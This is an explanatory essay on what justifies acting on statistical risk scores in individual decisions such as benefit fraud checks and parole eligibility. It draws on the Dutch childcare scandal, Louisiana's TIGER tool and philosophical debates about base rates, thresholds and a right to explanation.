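# What counts as adequate justification for a model-based risk score in individual decisions

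## What is a risk score, and what has to be justified when one is used on a person?

A risk score is a number or label, produced by a statistical model, that ranks people or estimates how likely each of them is to have or do something an organisation cares about. Lenders score applicants for the chance of default. Some American courts score defendants before trial for the chance that they will miss a hearing, employers score job applicants, schools score exam answers for signs of cheating, and benefit offices score claims for fraud and error. Organisations use scores mostly because they have more cases than their staff can examine closely, and scores help them decide which to examine first. But the model is built from other people's histories, and the person the decision is about may reasonably ask what those histories have to do with her. That person is the decision subject, and the official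 or organisation that acts on the score is the decision-maker.

### How a score comes about

Decision-makers use risk scores to estimate something they cannot observe. For example, a bank may want to know whether an applicant will repay, or a school may want to know whether a student cheated. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalize the procedure in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Each person has an unobserved property *y*, equal to 1 or 0, and a set of measured features *x* (such as salary, debts or exam answers) that correlate with it. Developers gather past cases, choose an outcome to stand for *y*, and fit a model that turns features into an estimated probability, *p̂(x)*. The decision-maker sets a threshold, *τ*, and acts on everyone whose *p̂(x)* exceeds *τ*.

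People make choices at every step of building a risk score, and the choice of which outcome to predict is easy to overlook. Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check for welfare applications. The city's public register of algorithms describes it as using historical data and 15 data points to select applications for further investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the city built the training set from its own past investigations and sent on any application that scored above 0.56. The model therefore learned from what earlier caseworkers had treated as suspicious, and if they had been quicker to suspect applicants who were not Dutch, the scores could reproduce that pattern. The city responded that its own analysis showed the model treating groups more equally than existing practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic it checked.

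The threshold is also a choice, and data cannot settle it. Any threshold lets some bad cases through and wrongly flags some good ones. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that how many of each error to accept is an ethical decision, for which the decision-maker must take responsibility.

*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in December 2025, outlines a model used on people who ask for an advance, which is money before their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The developers used the outcomes of past requests as the target and details of the claim as inputs, and the model outputs a probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee who looks at the available information and decides whether to pay. The employee sees no score and does not know whether a given request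 came from the model or from a control group that the department mixes in. The model therefore selects requests for a staff check before an advance is paid, not people for fraud investigation. This is consistent with a written answer that UK Parliament published as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), in which the department denied using machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

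### Ms A and the 10,000 claims

The published records give few raw counts, so this example uses invented numbers. A benefits office scores 10,000 claims. Of these, 200 are wrong, meaning that the claimant would receive money the rules do not allow, through fraud or an honest mistake. The office flags the 400 claims with the highest scores, and 120 of them are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
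|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,520 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The *base rate*, meaning how common the predicted outcome is among everyone the office scores, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Among flagged claims, the rate is 120 in 400, or 30%. The other 280 flagged claims are *false positives*, meaning correct claims that the office flagged. The office also missed 80 of the 200 wrong claims, or 40%.

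The 280 correct claims that were flagged make up 2.9% of the 9,800 correct claims and 70% of all flagged claims. The office can truthfully report that it flags fewer than 3% of the people who claim correctly, and a claimant's adviser can truthfully reply that most people on the list have nothing wrong with their claim. Both statements are true because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms can flag more correct claims than wrong ones.

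None of this makes the model a poor one. It finds 15 times as many wrong claims as the office would expect in 400 drawn at random, which is about 8. But a multiple like this needs to be reported with the base rate. DWP's fairness assessment of its Advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is around three times more effective than a random control group. That would mean 6% of the flagged claims are wrong if the base rate is 2%, or 60% if it is 20%, and a reader given only the multiple cannot tell which. The assessment also counts a referral as correct when the employee then refuses payment, so "correct" means that an official agreed with the referral. In the invented case we are told which claims are wrong, but a real office has to find out, and it seldom looks closely at the claims it did not flag.

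Ms A is one of the 400. Her score of 97 is a percentile, meaning that about 9,700 claims scored lower than hers. In her band, the flagged group, 30% of claims are wrong, so on that figure alone her claim is more likely to be correct than not. The score is very easy to misread as a 97% chance that her claim is wrong.

People do misread scores in this way, or at least the scales invite it. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4*, from a non-profit coalition's guidance on criminal-justice tools, describes a five-level American pretrial scale on which a reader would naturally take the top level to mean a risk of 80% or more. Only 35% of the defendants at that level failed to appear or were rearrested. A small difference in rank can also correspond to a large difference in probability. Labels are just as easy to misread. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal risk assessment, points out that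 a developer might use "high risk" for every probability from 0.50 to 0.99, and that agencies often adjust the categories afterwards until the spread of risk matches what they expected.

Even a score expressed as a probability may not behave like one. A model has good *calibration* when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the claims it puts at 30% turn out to be wrong. Cen, Siderius and colleagues, in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, warn that many neural-network outputs are treated as probabilities only because they fall between 0 and 1. They also ask what a 20% chance of success would mean for a job applicant. It might reflect her abilities, or only that the one other chemistry graduate the firm ever hired did badly. Ms A's 97 cannot be tested for calibration until somebody counts outcomes in her band. The resulting 30% is an average over 400 people, which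 leaves open how much anyone can conclude about her alone.

The model used her changes of address, late forms and household type. After she was flagged, a caseworker opened her file and found a wage record, which the model had not used.

### Three decisions behind one letter

Suppose Ms A gets a letter stopping her benefit. If we ask whether this is justified, we could be asking whether the office was right to use the model, to trust her score, or to stop her benefit. People often present an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

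Whether to use the model at all is a question about the 10,000 claims as a whole. In its fairness assessment, DWP argued that demanding evidence from everybody before any advance would burden every legitimate claimant, that the model beat random selection, and that requests the model referred and staff then approved took a median of one day longer. The department also found that non-UK nationals and some age groups were referred at higher rates, without a higher share of those referrals being correct. It undertook to retrain the model and judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using it in the meantime. A reader might question that judgment, because age was the only legally protected characteristic the department had enough data to test. Even if the whole assessment is correct, it does not show whether a particular refusal was right.

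Trusting the score means trusting Ms A's 97 in particular. Her file may be wrong about how often she moved, or the office may have logged her forms late when she sent them on time. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish errors in the data from errors in the model. They write *x̃* for the features on file and *x* for the true features, and *p̂* for the fitted model and *p* for the true probability. Either kind of error can put someone on the wrong side of the threshold. Even without errors, a claimant with a true 30% probability of having claimed incorrectly will usually turn out to have claimed correctly.

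The office also has to justify the action it takes, and harsher actions need stronger reasons because mistakes do more harm. With the same score of 97, it might read her file, ask for payslips, suspend her payments or accuse her of fraud. A 30% chance of finding something is a good reason to open a file. But if the office suspended all 400 claims on that basis, it would cut off 280 people who were entitled to the money.

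The wage record is part of the justification for the action. It played no part in the flag and does not show that the model works. It is *primary evidence*, meaning an underlying record rather than a model's output about her. If it shows earnings that she should have declared and did not, it is a reason to correct her payments that would hold even if the office had never bought a model.

### Explanation, justification, recourse and contestation

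An *explanation* describes how a score or decision came about, while a *justification* gives reasons that make the decision defensible. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a refused loan. The bank explains that the applicant's income is below the threshold for covering the instalments. That may be accurate, but the applicant can still ask why the threshold is set at that level. An answer would have to draw on the bank's lending policy and the reasons behind it. Likewise, the office can accurately tell Ms A that two changes of address and some late paperwork raised her score, and she can still ask why moving house should be grounds for losing benefit.

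Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes the same point with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at an idea) and the context of justification (what supports it). The model's internal logic belongs to discovery, and legal, procedural and social norms supply the justification. This fits Ms A's case rather well, because the score led the caseworker to the file, but any decision about her payments has to rest on what was in it.

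If a justification need not describe how the model works, a decision-maker can pick whichever one sounds acceptable. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an employer who rejects everyone living outside an affluent district and says it wants to support the local economy, a respectable reason that may hide a discriminatory one. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) borrows a rule from administrative law to prevent this. Under that rule, only the reasons the decision-maker relied on when it made the decision count. Suppose the office stopped Ms A's money on Monday because of her score of 97 and found the wage record on Thursday. The record could justify a new decision on Thursday, but not the one made on Monday.

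The other two terms concern what Ms A can do about the decision. *Recourse* is what a person could change to get a different decision next time, while *contestation* is showing that a decision already made was wrong and should be reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, since the person accepts the decision as sound and asks how to do better. Contestation is backward-looking and adversarial. Advice to send her forms in on time gives Ms A recourse, but it doesn't help if her complaint is that the claim was correct. To contest the decision, she needs something like proof that the wages belong to another person with her name. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first.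 Ms A still has to provide that evidence, whereas developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable.

Huang and Grote use "justification" more narrowly than the definition above. They apply it only to the use of a model across everyone it might score, because the information that supports deploying a model differs from what one person needs to challenge a result. They note that Dishaw (2025) disagrees, holding that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Huang and Grote are right that the two kinds of information differ, but it doesn't follow that the single decision needs no defence of its own. Their account also assumes full automation, which they admit is often unrealistic. If a caseworker reads Ms A's file and stops her payment, the caseworker has made a decision about her and can be asked for reasons. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) allow for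 both kinds of justification in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, calling those for a system "global" and those for an individual outcome "local".

### Who reads the explanation

The caseworker reads the score before any action has been taken, and has to decide how much weight to give the flag and where to look next. A score of "97" is almost useless for this. It helps somewhat to know which inputs were used and that about three in ten claims in this band turn out to be wrong. She can then see that she should expect to find nothing and that household type is not a lead.

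A *reviewer* (a supervisor, appeal body, regulator or court) examines the decision later, usually with only the file. Brandes asks that the reviewer be able to use the record to explain the outcome, see the limits of what the record establishes, work through the decision again or learn why that is impossible, and challenge the decision. So the reviewer of Ms A's case needs to know which items the caseworker had at the time and which of them she relied on. Brandes adds that a decision can still be wrong even if its record meets all these requirements. Legal requirements for what an office must record are a separate matter and vary from place to place.

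Ms A wants to know whether to accept the decision, fix something or fight it. Tajouri and colleagues would explain the decision in terms of her own situation rather than the model's weights. Kolářová and Schmude go further and argue that people in her position ask why an outcome is right at least as much as how a system reached it. They add that institutions, not the people they decide about, should be responsible for checking whether a system is legitimate. Ms A cannot audit 10,000 claims, but she can say whose wages are in the record if someone tells her that the decision rests on it.

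## Why can a score not justify itself?

Suppose the letter that stops Ms A's benefit gives only one reason, that the office has assessed her as high risk. She phones to ask why, and an official tells her that she scored 97. This doesn't explain the assessment, because the score and "high risk" are the same finding. The score is a conclusion inferred from past cases and from what is on file about her, so an official who cites it as the reason for believing it is only repeating the conclusion. A surveyor would be doing the same if she said a bridge was unsafe because she had rated it unsafe.

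The score is circular only as an answer to why the office thinks Ms A is a risk. The office can also offer it as a reason for doing something, such as opening her file or stopping her benefit. That use isn't circular, and the score gives some support for acting, since 30% of the claims in her band are wrong, compared with 2% overall. But to get from "she scored 97" to "we should stop her benefit", the office has to assume five more things, and the score is not evidence for any of them.

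### What the office has to assume

1. The inputs are true of Ms A. Freiesleben and colleagues give examples of how they might not be: a credit history may contain duplicate entries, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. People usually know only the data they supplied themselves, so such errors can sit in a file unnoticed.
2. The model fits people like her. Huang and Grote note that models often do very well in training and then fail in use, because the population has changed or because the model relied on an incidental pattern. Who counts as "like her" is a hard question in itself, and equally good models can disagree about one person.
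3. The recorded outcome is the one that matters. It may be only a stand-in, as when developers use health costs to represent health needs. In a benefits office, "staff corrected the payment" may stand in for "the claim was wrong".
4. The threshold is defensible. The office flagged 400 claims, and it could have flagged 200 or 1,000.
5. The action suits the risk. A probability that is high enough for a phone call may be far too low for an accusation.

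Ms A's score would be 97 whether or not these assumptions were true. The model calculates it from whatever is on file, without testing whether her forms were really late. The score also stays the same whatever the office plans to do to her. Support for the assumptions has to come from elsewhere, such as postmarks, a test of the model on recent claims, or an argument about the consequences of a mistake.

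### Three decisions that can come apart

Freiesleben and colleagues formalize part of this by defining three decisions about the same person. A decision of 1 means that the office treats the claim as wrong, and 0 means that it does not. As before, *y* is the truth about the claim, *x* the claimant's true features, *x̃* the features on file, *p* the true probability given the features, *p̂* the model's estimate and *τ* the threshold.

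| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *d⋆* = *y* |
| Epistemically correct | *d(x)* = 1 if *p(x)* > *τ*, otherwise 0 |
| Actual | *d̂(x̃)* = 1 if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*, otherwise 0 |

The normatively correct decision, *d⋆*, matches the truth. The label "normatively" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the decision fits a principle the decision-maker has adopted, such as correcting wrong claims, whether or not that principle is good. The epistemically correct decision, *d(x)*, is the one the person's true features warrant. The office has only estimates and records, so it can produce only the actual decision. A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from *d⋆* and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from *d(x)*.

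Each gap can exist while Ms A's score stays at 97. In the first case, nobody has made a mistake. Her file is accurate and the model's estimate is right, so the office should flag her under its own standard. Her claim is still correct, as are 280 of the 400 flagged claims. The decision is normatively but not epistemically contestable.

Suppose her forms arrived on time but lay in the post room for a week before anyone stamped them. With the right dates she would have fallen below the cut-off, so *d(x)* is 0 while *d̂(x̃)* is 1. Or suppose the file is accurate but the model is out of date. In its training data, people who moved twice had often also failed to report a change in their household. Rents have since risen and many people with correct claims now move often, so the model's estimate for someone with her features is too high.

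A decision can also be right despite an error. If the office wrongly recorded her forms as late, but the wage record later shows earnings she should have declared, the decision is right about her claim only by luck, because her true features did not warrant it. The caseworker would see the same score of 97 in all of these cases.

The definitions cover the model's inputs and fit, but they take *y* and *τ* as given. If *y* stands for the wrong outcome, a decision can be correct in both senses and still fail to address what the office should care about. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also dispute the decision-maker's principles or argue that its threshold leads to too many false accusations.

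### Why the threshold is a value judgement

Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong when acting on uncertain evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want better evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

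The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold *τ*. Suppose that missing a wrong claim causes a loss *M*, a false accusation causes a loss *F*, and correct decisions cause no loss. If a claim has probability *p* of being wrong, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from accusing the claimant and *pM* from leaving her alone. Accusing her has the lower expected loss only when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*. This happens when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), so *τ* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

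Suppose a missed wrong claim costs £600, and someone at the office values the harm of a false accusation, including unpaid rent, distress and months of appeals, at £5,400. The threshold for accusing is then 5,400 / 6,000, or 90%, and Ms A, at 30%, is far below it. If the office only plans to read her file, a needless check might cost £60. The threshold then drops to 60 / 660, about 9%, and she is well above it. Accusing everyone in the flagged group would do £1,512,000 of harm to the 280 people with correct claims to prevent £72,000 of wrong payments.

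The weak point in this calculation is the £5,400 assigned to a false accusation. That figure is not in any of the 10,000 claims, and collecting more data would not reveal it. An official who thought a false accusation cost only £200 would get a threshold of 25% and accuse Ms A, using the same model and the same score.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A model that outputs a probability comes close to this, but if Jeffrey is right, the office must make the whole value judgement itself and can't claim that the score settled it. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that researchers also make such judgements earlier, when they choose methods and classify unclear evidence. For instance, somebody had to decide whether an unanswered letter was enough to label a past claim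 "wrong" in the data used to build the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly reclaimed money from thousands of parents, often over small errors. The authority used a model that ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on applications for housing and childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reported that civil servants had to review the people it flagged without any information on why they had scored high. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, confirms this and adds that the staff did not know the score either. They checked each application against the legal requirements.

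These officials never saw a score, so they were not citing one as their reason. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also hides the score from reviewers, which has the advantage that they cannot defer to it. But it also kept the Dutch reviewers from noticing when the grounds for a flag were mistaken or improper. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A caseworker who knew why such an application had been flagged might have objected years earlier.

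The score also delayed new applicants' first payments before any official had looked at their applications. The delay sometimes lasted several months, and the ministry concedes that this could put people in financial difficulty. The score was the only reason for the delay, because nobody had yet found a fault in these applications. The authority set the number of reviews, and so the cut-off, by how many staff were free, which the ministry says was meant to keep delays short. The cut-off did not reflect a judgment about the harm of delaying a correct claim.

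A reduced benefit does not prove that the claim was wrong, so a high rate of reductions does not show that the model selected the right applications. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of what happened after selection, reports that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of nearly 93,000 selected applications. But the ministry admits in its letter that staff wrongly corrected benefits when applicants did not send in papers or the authority failed to register them properly. In the study's sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, staff requested information in 448 cases, got no reply or an incomplete one in 221, and sent a reminder in only 71 of those. The developers then used reviewed applications as new examples for the model. A payslip lost in the office could therefore enter the data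 as an incorrect claim and help to raise the scores of similar people.

The study found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. In the childcare comparison group, reminders were even rarer, at 14 out of 197. This is decent evidence that the harshness came from the benefits system as a whole and not from the model, although the comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether the selections were right. They quote a parliamentary inquiry which found that the authority built the model to find applications likely to contain errors, then confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. A high score for likely errors, such as miscounted childcare hours, does not justify treating a parent as a fraudster.

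### Louisiana's parole law

Louisiana gives a risk category more power than the Dutch authority gave its scores. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the parole committee may release a prisoner only if he meets a list of conditions, including a "low-risk level designation" from an approved assessment tool. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the rule is still in force and that the board schedules a hearing only after a prisoner has met the risk threshold and the other requirements.

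In April 2025 ProPublica and Verite News reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials told him by letter that he was no longer eligible because the state's risk tool, TIGER, rated him a moderate risk. At least 70 prisoners lost hearings this way between August and mid-December 2024. Most of the tool's inputs are facts about the past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and none concerns what a prisoner has done in prison to reform.

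Once a legislature has made a low rating a condition of parole, "your rating is moderate" fully explains why a prisoner fails the condition. This is the best defence of the letter to Alexander against the charge of circularity, but it shifts the burden of justification from officials to lawmakers. They have to explain why the line between low and moderate should decide who gets a hearing, and why TIGER should draw it. State officials and university researchers developed TIGER to work out which classes or counselling a prisoner needed, with the most help going to those at highest risk, so its score may be a poor reason for refusing a hearing even if it is good for assigning counselling.

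The state's own exceptions make the rule harder to defend on public safety grounds alone. In 2025, ProPublica reported, lawmakers dropped the low-risk requirement for prisoners paroled for deportation. The board's executive director called this fundamentally different from ordinary parole. It may be, but the difference is in what the state wants to do with the prisoner, not in his risk. Some prisoners whose scores bar them from parole still leave early, because the law requires their release once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The board now reviews risk information about this group to decide whether particular supervision conditions would help them, which is much closer to the tool's purpose.

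### Is a score like an expert's opinion?

A defender of scores can accept all of this and still object that the same argument would rule out expert opinion. Courts and offices rely every day on doctors, surveyors and accountants whose reasoning nobody present could reproduce. If their opinions count as evidence, the defender can argue, a score should too. Louisiana used to treat TIGER scores roughly this way. LSU, the state university whose researchers helped develop the tool, describes how law students cited favourable scores when arguing for a prisoner's release. Andrew Hundley, whom a court had sentenced to life without parole at 15, won parole in 2016 with the help of a low score and lawyers who argued his case.

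The comparison is partly right, because a score is evidence, and a caseworker who ignored a rise from 2% to 30% would be making a mistake. But it fails once someone has given an opinion, because the caseworker can question that person. Suppose an experienced investigator reads Ms A's file and says it looks wrong. The caseworker can ask what she noticed. If the answer is the late forms, the caseworker can ask whether they really were late, and whether it would matter that Ms A was in hospital that month. The caseworker can also ask whether the investigator has dealt with many people in temporary housing, whether "wrong" means fraud or a slip, and whether she is sure enough to stop a family's income. These questions cover all five of the office's assumptions, and the investigator may change her mind as she answers.

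A risk score cannot take account of information that the model has no input for. A caseworker with access to the model could correct a date and run it again to see whether the date mattered, but could not enter a hospital stay, because it is not among the model's inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast this with a professor who suspects a student of cheating and can consider any drafts, handwritten notes or document version history the student produces. They call such material *overruling evidence*. Their argument appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should rest on all the evidence available.

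They also offer a proof that ideal predictions based on more features lead to no more wrong decisions on average. This holds in general only when the threshold is one half. At other thresholds, the number of errors can rise, but their weighted total cannot, if the weights are those the threshold implies. With better information, an office that opens files at a predicted risk of 9% might open more of them needlessly while missing fewer wrong claims. The corrected result still supports their conclusion that a decision-maker should listen to evidence the model left out, at least when doing so takes little effort.

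Human experts act on hunches, and some invent their reasons afterwards. But when an investigator cites late forms, a colleague can check the dates, and if the forms were on time, her opinion loses its support. A model's developers can do part of the same job. Huang and Grote assign experts the work of documenting, testing and monitoring a model, and those experts can answer questions about how well it fits recent claims. They have never seen Ms A's file, though, so somebody at the office has to answer for the dates in it and for the decision to stop her money. A defender might say that a long enough record of being right would make such questions unnecessary, but that is a claim about reliability and needs its own argument.

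A Louisiana hearing in 2021, before the law changed, shows how a parole board can question a score. Alonzo Allen had the same moderate rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. According to ProPublica, a board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was possible. His prison's warden told the board that Allen had worked to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck and had kept to the terms of his parole. His success doesn't show that the rating was mistaken, since plenty of people at moderate risk never reoffend. But the board had heard evidence about him that the tool did not use. Alexander had similar evidence, which the new law prevented him from presenting to the board.

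## Is a good track record enough, without reasons about the person?

A person can accept that a score is not evidence of its own accuracy and still defend acting on it because the model has a good track record. People trust a thermometer because it has been right before, though few could explain how it works. By the same argument, an office may act on a model's scores if the model has been right often enough. The opposing view is that an official who takes away someone's money or liberty owes that person reasons about them specifically, however good the model's record.

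### The case for the track record

Testers can establish how reliable a model is without understanding how it works. They set aside some past cases, run the model on them and count its mistakes. If there are enough cases and they resemble those the model will be used on, the error rate in the test is a good estimate of the rate in practice. Huang and Grote note that this reasoning is purely inductive, so it doesn't depend on anyone seeing inside the model.

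In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this idea into a position they called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Karin Jongsma applied to medical AI in 2021. On their view, a doctor may trust the dose a medical system recommends because the system mostly gives trustworthy results. But they require more than a good test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a model that rates criminality from photographs of faces. Even if the model did well in a test, it would fail the reliabilist standard, because experts have no reason to treat the shape of a face as a sign of crime.

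Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long justified treatments by evidence that they work, even when nobody knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London limits his conclusion to fields where nobody understands the underlying causes well. In those fields, he argues, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests.

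A benefits office could also lose accuracy by switching to a more explainable model. Suppose it replaced its model with a simpler one that any caseworker could follow, and the simpler model found 90 wrong claims among its 400 flags instead of 120. The office would miss 30 more wrong claims and flag 310 people with correct claims instead of 280. Offices may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability, though, since Buijsman reports that studies have found no clear trade-off between them.

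Buijsman links these arguments to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified, even if wrong, because the court followed the procedure. By the same reasoning, the office would have treated Ms A justly if it applied a good procedure to her consistently. But trials are an awkward example for anyone who wants to do without reasons, since they are reliable partly because the accused can answer the evidence.

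John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding a full account of a model's inner workings applies a double standard. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she cannot report what happened in her brain, and nobody asks her to. In their view, we should expect the same level of explanation from a model as from a person.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would do people good. She doubts that this gives them a right to explanations, because a right has to be important enough to justify the burden of fulfilling it. With complex models, it may be impossible to find out which factors made the difference. Even when a lender can say that a short loan history made the difference, an applicant may want to know why loan history matters. A long one could be a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely of being well off. The applicant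 is then asking for a reason, and Taylor thinks it makes no more sense to ask an algorithm for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained. Meeting all such requests would also mean scrutinising banks, hospitals and governments far more closely than actuaries or bank managers ever were.

Taylor would judge systems by their results instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. She admits it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to an explanation in most cases because it would be superfluous, impossible to fulfil or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. In *A Right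 to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq similarly doubts the case for a right to have a human decide, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be better.

Taylor's comparison with the cloud is fair for algorithms, but Ms A is asking the office, which chose the model and sent her the letter. Taylor answers that organisations usually keep their reasons secret too. That may be true of many, but it hardly justifies secrecy in a benefits office that could simply tell her its reasons.

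### What the record is a record of

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but argues that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to outcomes because people usually make the final decision. In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse, and put in less effort, than those whose system was 75% accurate. The relevant track record is therefore that of the model and the staff together.

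Benefits offices may also lack an independent way to check a model's predictions. A hospital can check a cancer-detection model against biopsies, whose results don't depend on what the model predicted. A benefits office may have only its own staff's corrections, which can also be mistaken, as the Dutch case showed.

The model in Ms A's office has a solid record, but at 30% that record doesn't justify stopping her benefit. To test whether a record could ever be enough, suppose a neighbouring office has a better model, and 95% of the claims in its top band are wrong. That is above the 90% threshold for accusing someone, which we calculated from the harm done by each kind of mistake. Should the neighbouring office accuse everyone in the band?

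### The case for reasons

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to influence the rules that apply to you, plan your life around them, and challenge officials who apply them wrongly or unfairly. She argues that people need these abilities wherever an institution has power over them and they can't realistically avoid it, which is true of most people who claim benefits. One of her examples is a scoring model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain why the city had dismissed them.

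Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm shows why a score alone is little use. Several employers turned Behm down for low-skill jobs after he took personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of legal help, and Vredenburgh argues that they need to know why an employer thinks a test result matters for the job, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have grounds for a complaint.

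She answers the objection about cost by asking for less. Decision-makers would have to explain the general rules and the reasons for them, but would not usually have to report their motives in each case. Claimants would have access to free experts, much as caseworkers once helped people through the welfare system. For example, an Australian system for finding welfare debts treated yearly income as if people had earned it evenly across the year, and it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case. This worked because the flaw was simple and people could tell whether it affected them. If Ms A's forms had sat in the post room for a week, she could not have learned this from a description of the general rules.

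Dishaw (2025) does ask for reasons about the particular decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, give a different account of what can be wrong with relying on an opaque system. They argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern how accurate the evidence is, whether it is morally acceptable to use, and whether the decision-maker has ignored other available evidence. On this view, the neighbouring office may wrong a claimant by leaving her file unopened, even if the score turns out to be right. An official who never used a model would have the same duty to open the file, so this doesn't hold machines to a higher standard.

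Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, discusses what decision-makers owe the public. Computational systems let a few people exercise power over many others. Lazar argues that those few must not only use this power for good ends but also follow proper procedures and have the authority to act, and the people who gave them that authority must be able to check that they do. He asks us to imagine a state that exercises power for good ends but whose citizens could never find out whether it was acting legitimately. A secret track record, however good, would be open to the same objection. Publishing it would help, but Lazar's idea of proper procedure also requires that a person facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and reasons for it and defend herself.

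### The gatecrasher and the bus

Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about the neighbouring office's problem long before anyone scored benefit claims. In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There were no tickets and no witnesses. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not. By that standard the organisers should win against him and against each of the other 999 spectators, including the 499 people who have already paid. A court that cared only about the number of mistakes would accept this, since finding everyone liable gives 499 wrong verdicts and finding nobody liable gives 501.

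The other standard example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case. A bus had forced Betty Smith off the road at night, and the main evidence against the defendant was that no other company had a licence to run buses on that street. The court held that favourable odds were not enough. In the philosophers' version, a bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses. Most people would not make the company pay on that basis.

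If the evidence is a witness who says the bus was blue, instead of the traffic figure, the probability can still be 80%. This is so if she gets colours right 80% of the time and blue and red buses are equally common on her street. In experiments the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, participants gave similar probabilities for both kinds of evidence but were far less willing to hold a company liable on the traffic figures.

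One practical reason for this reluctance is that if courts decided such cases by market share, Blue Bus would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus and its smaller competitor for none, so the competitor would have less reason to drive carefully. David Kaye suggested another reason in 1979. If someone sues with only a percentage, we may wonder why she has no better evidence, and the lack of it may itself make her claim less likely to be true. This is a serious problem for the neighbouring office, which has the claimant's file and can ask her for payslips. But many people would still refuse to hold Blue Bus liable if nobody could have found more evidence, and philosophers have tried to explain why.

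### Three attempts to explain the difference

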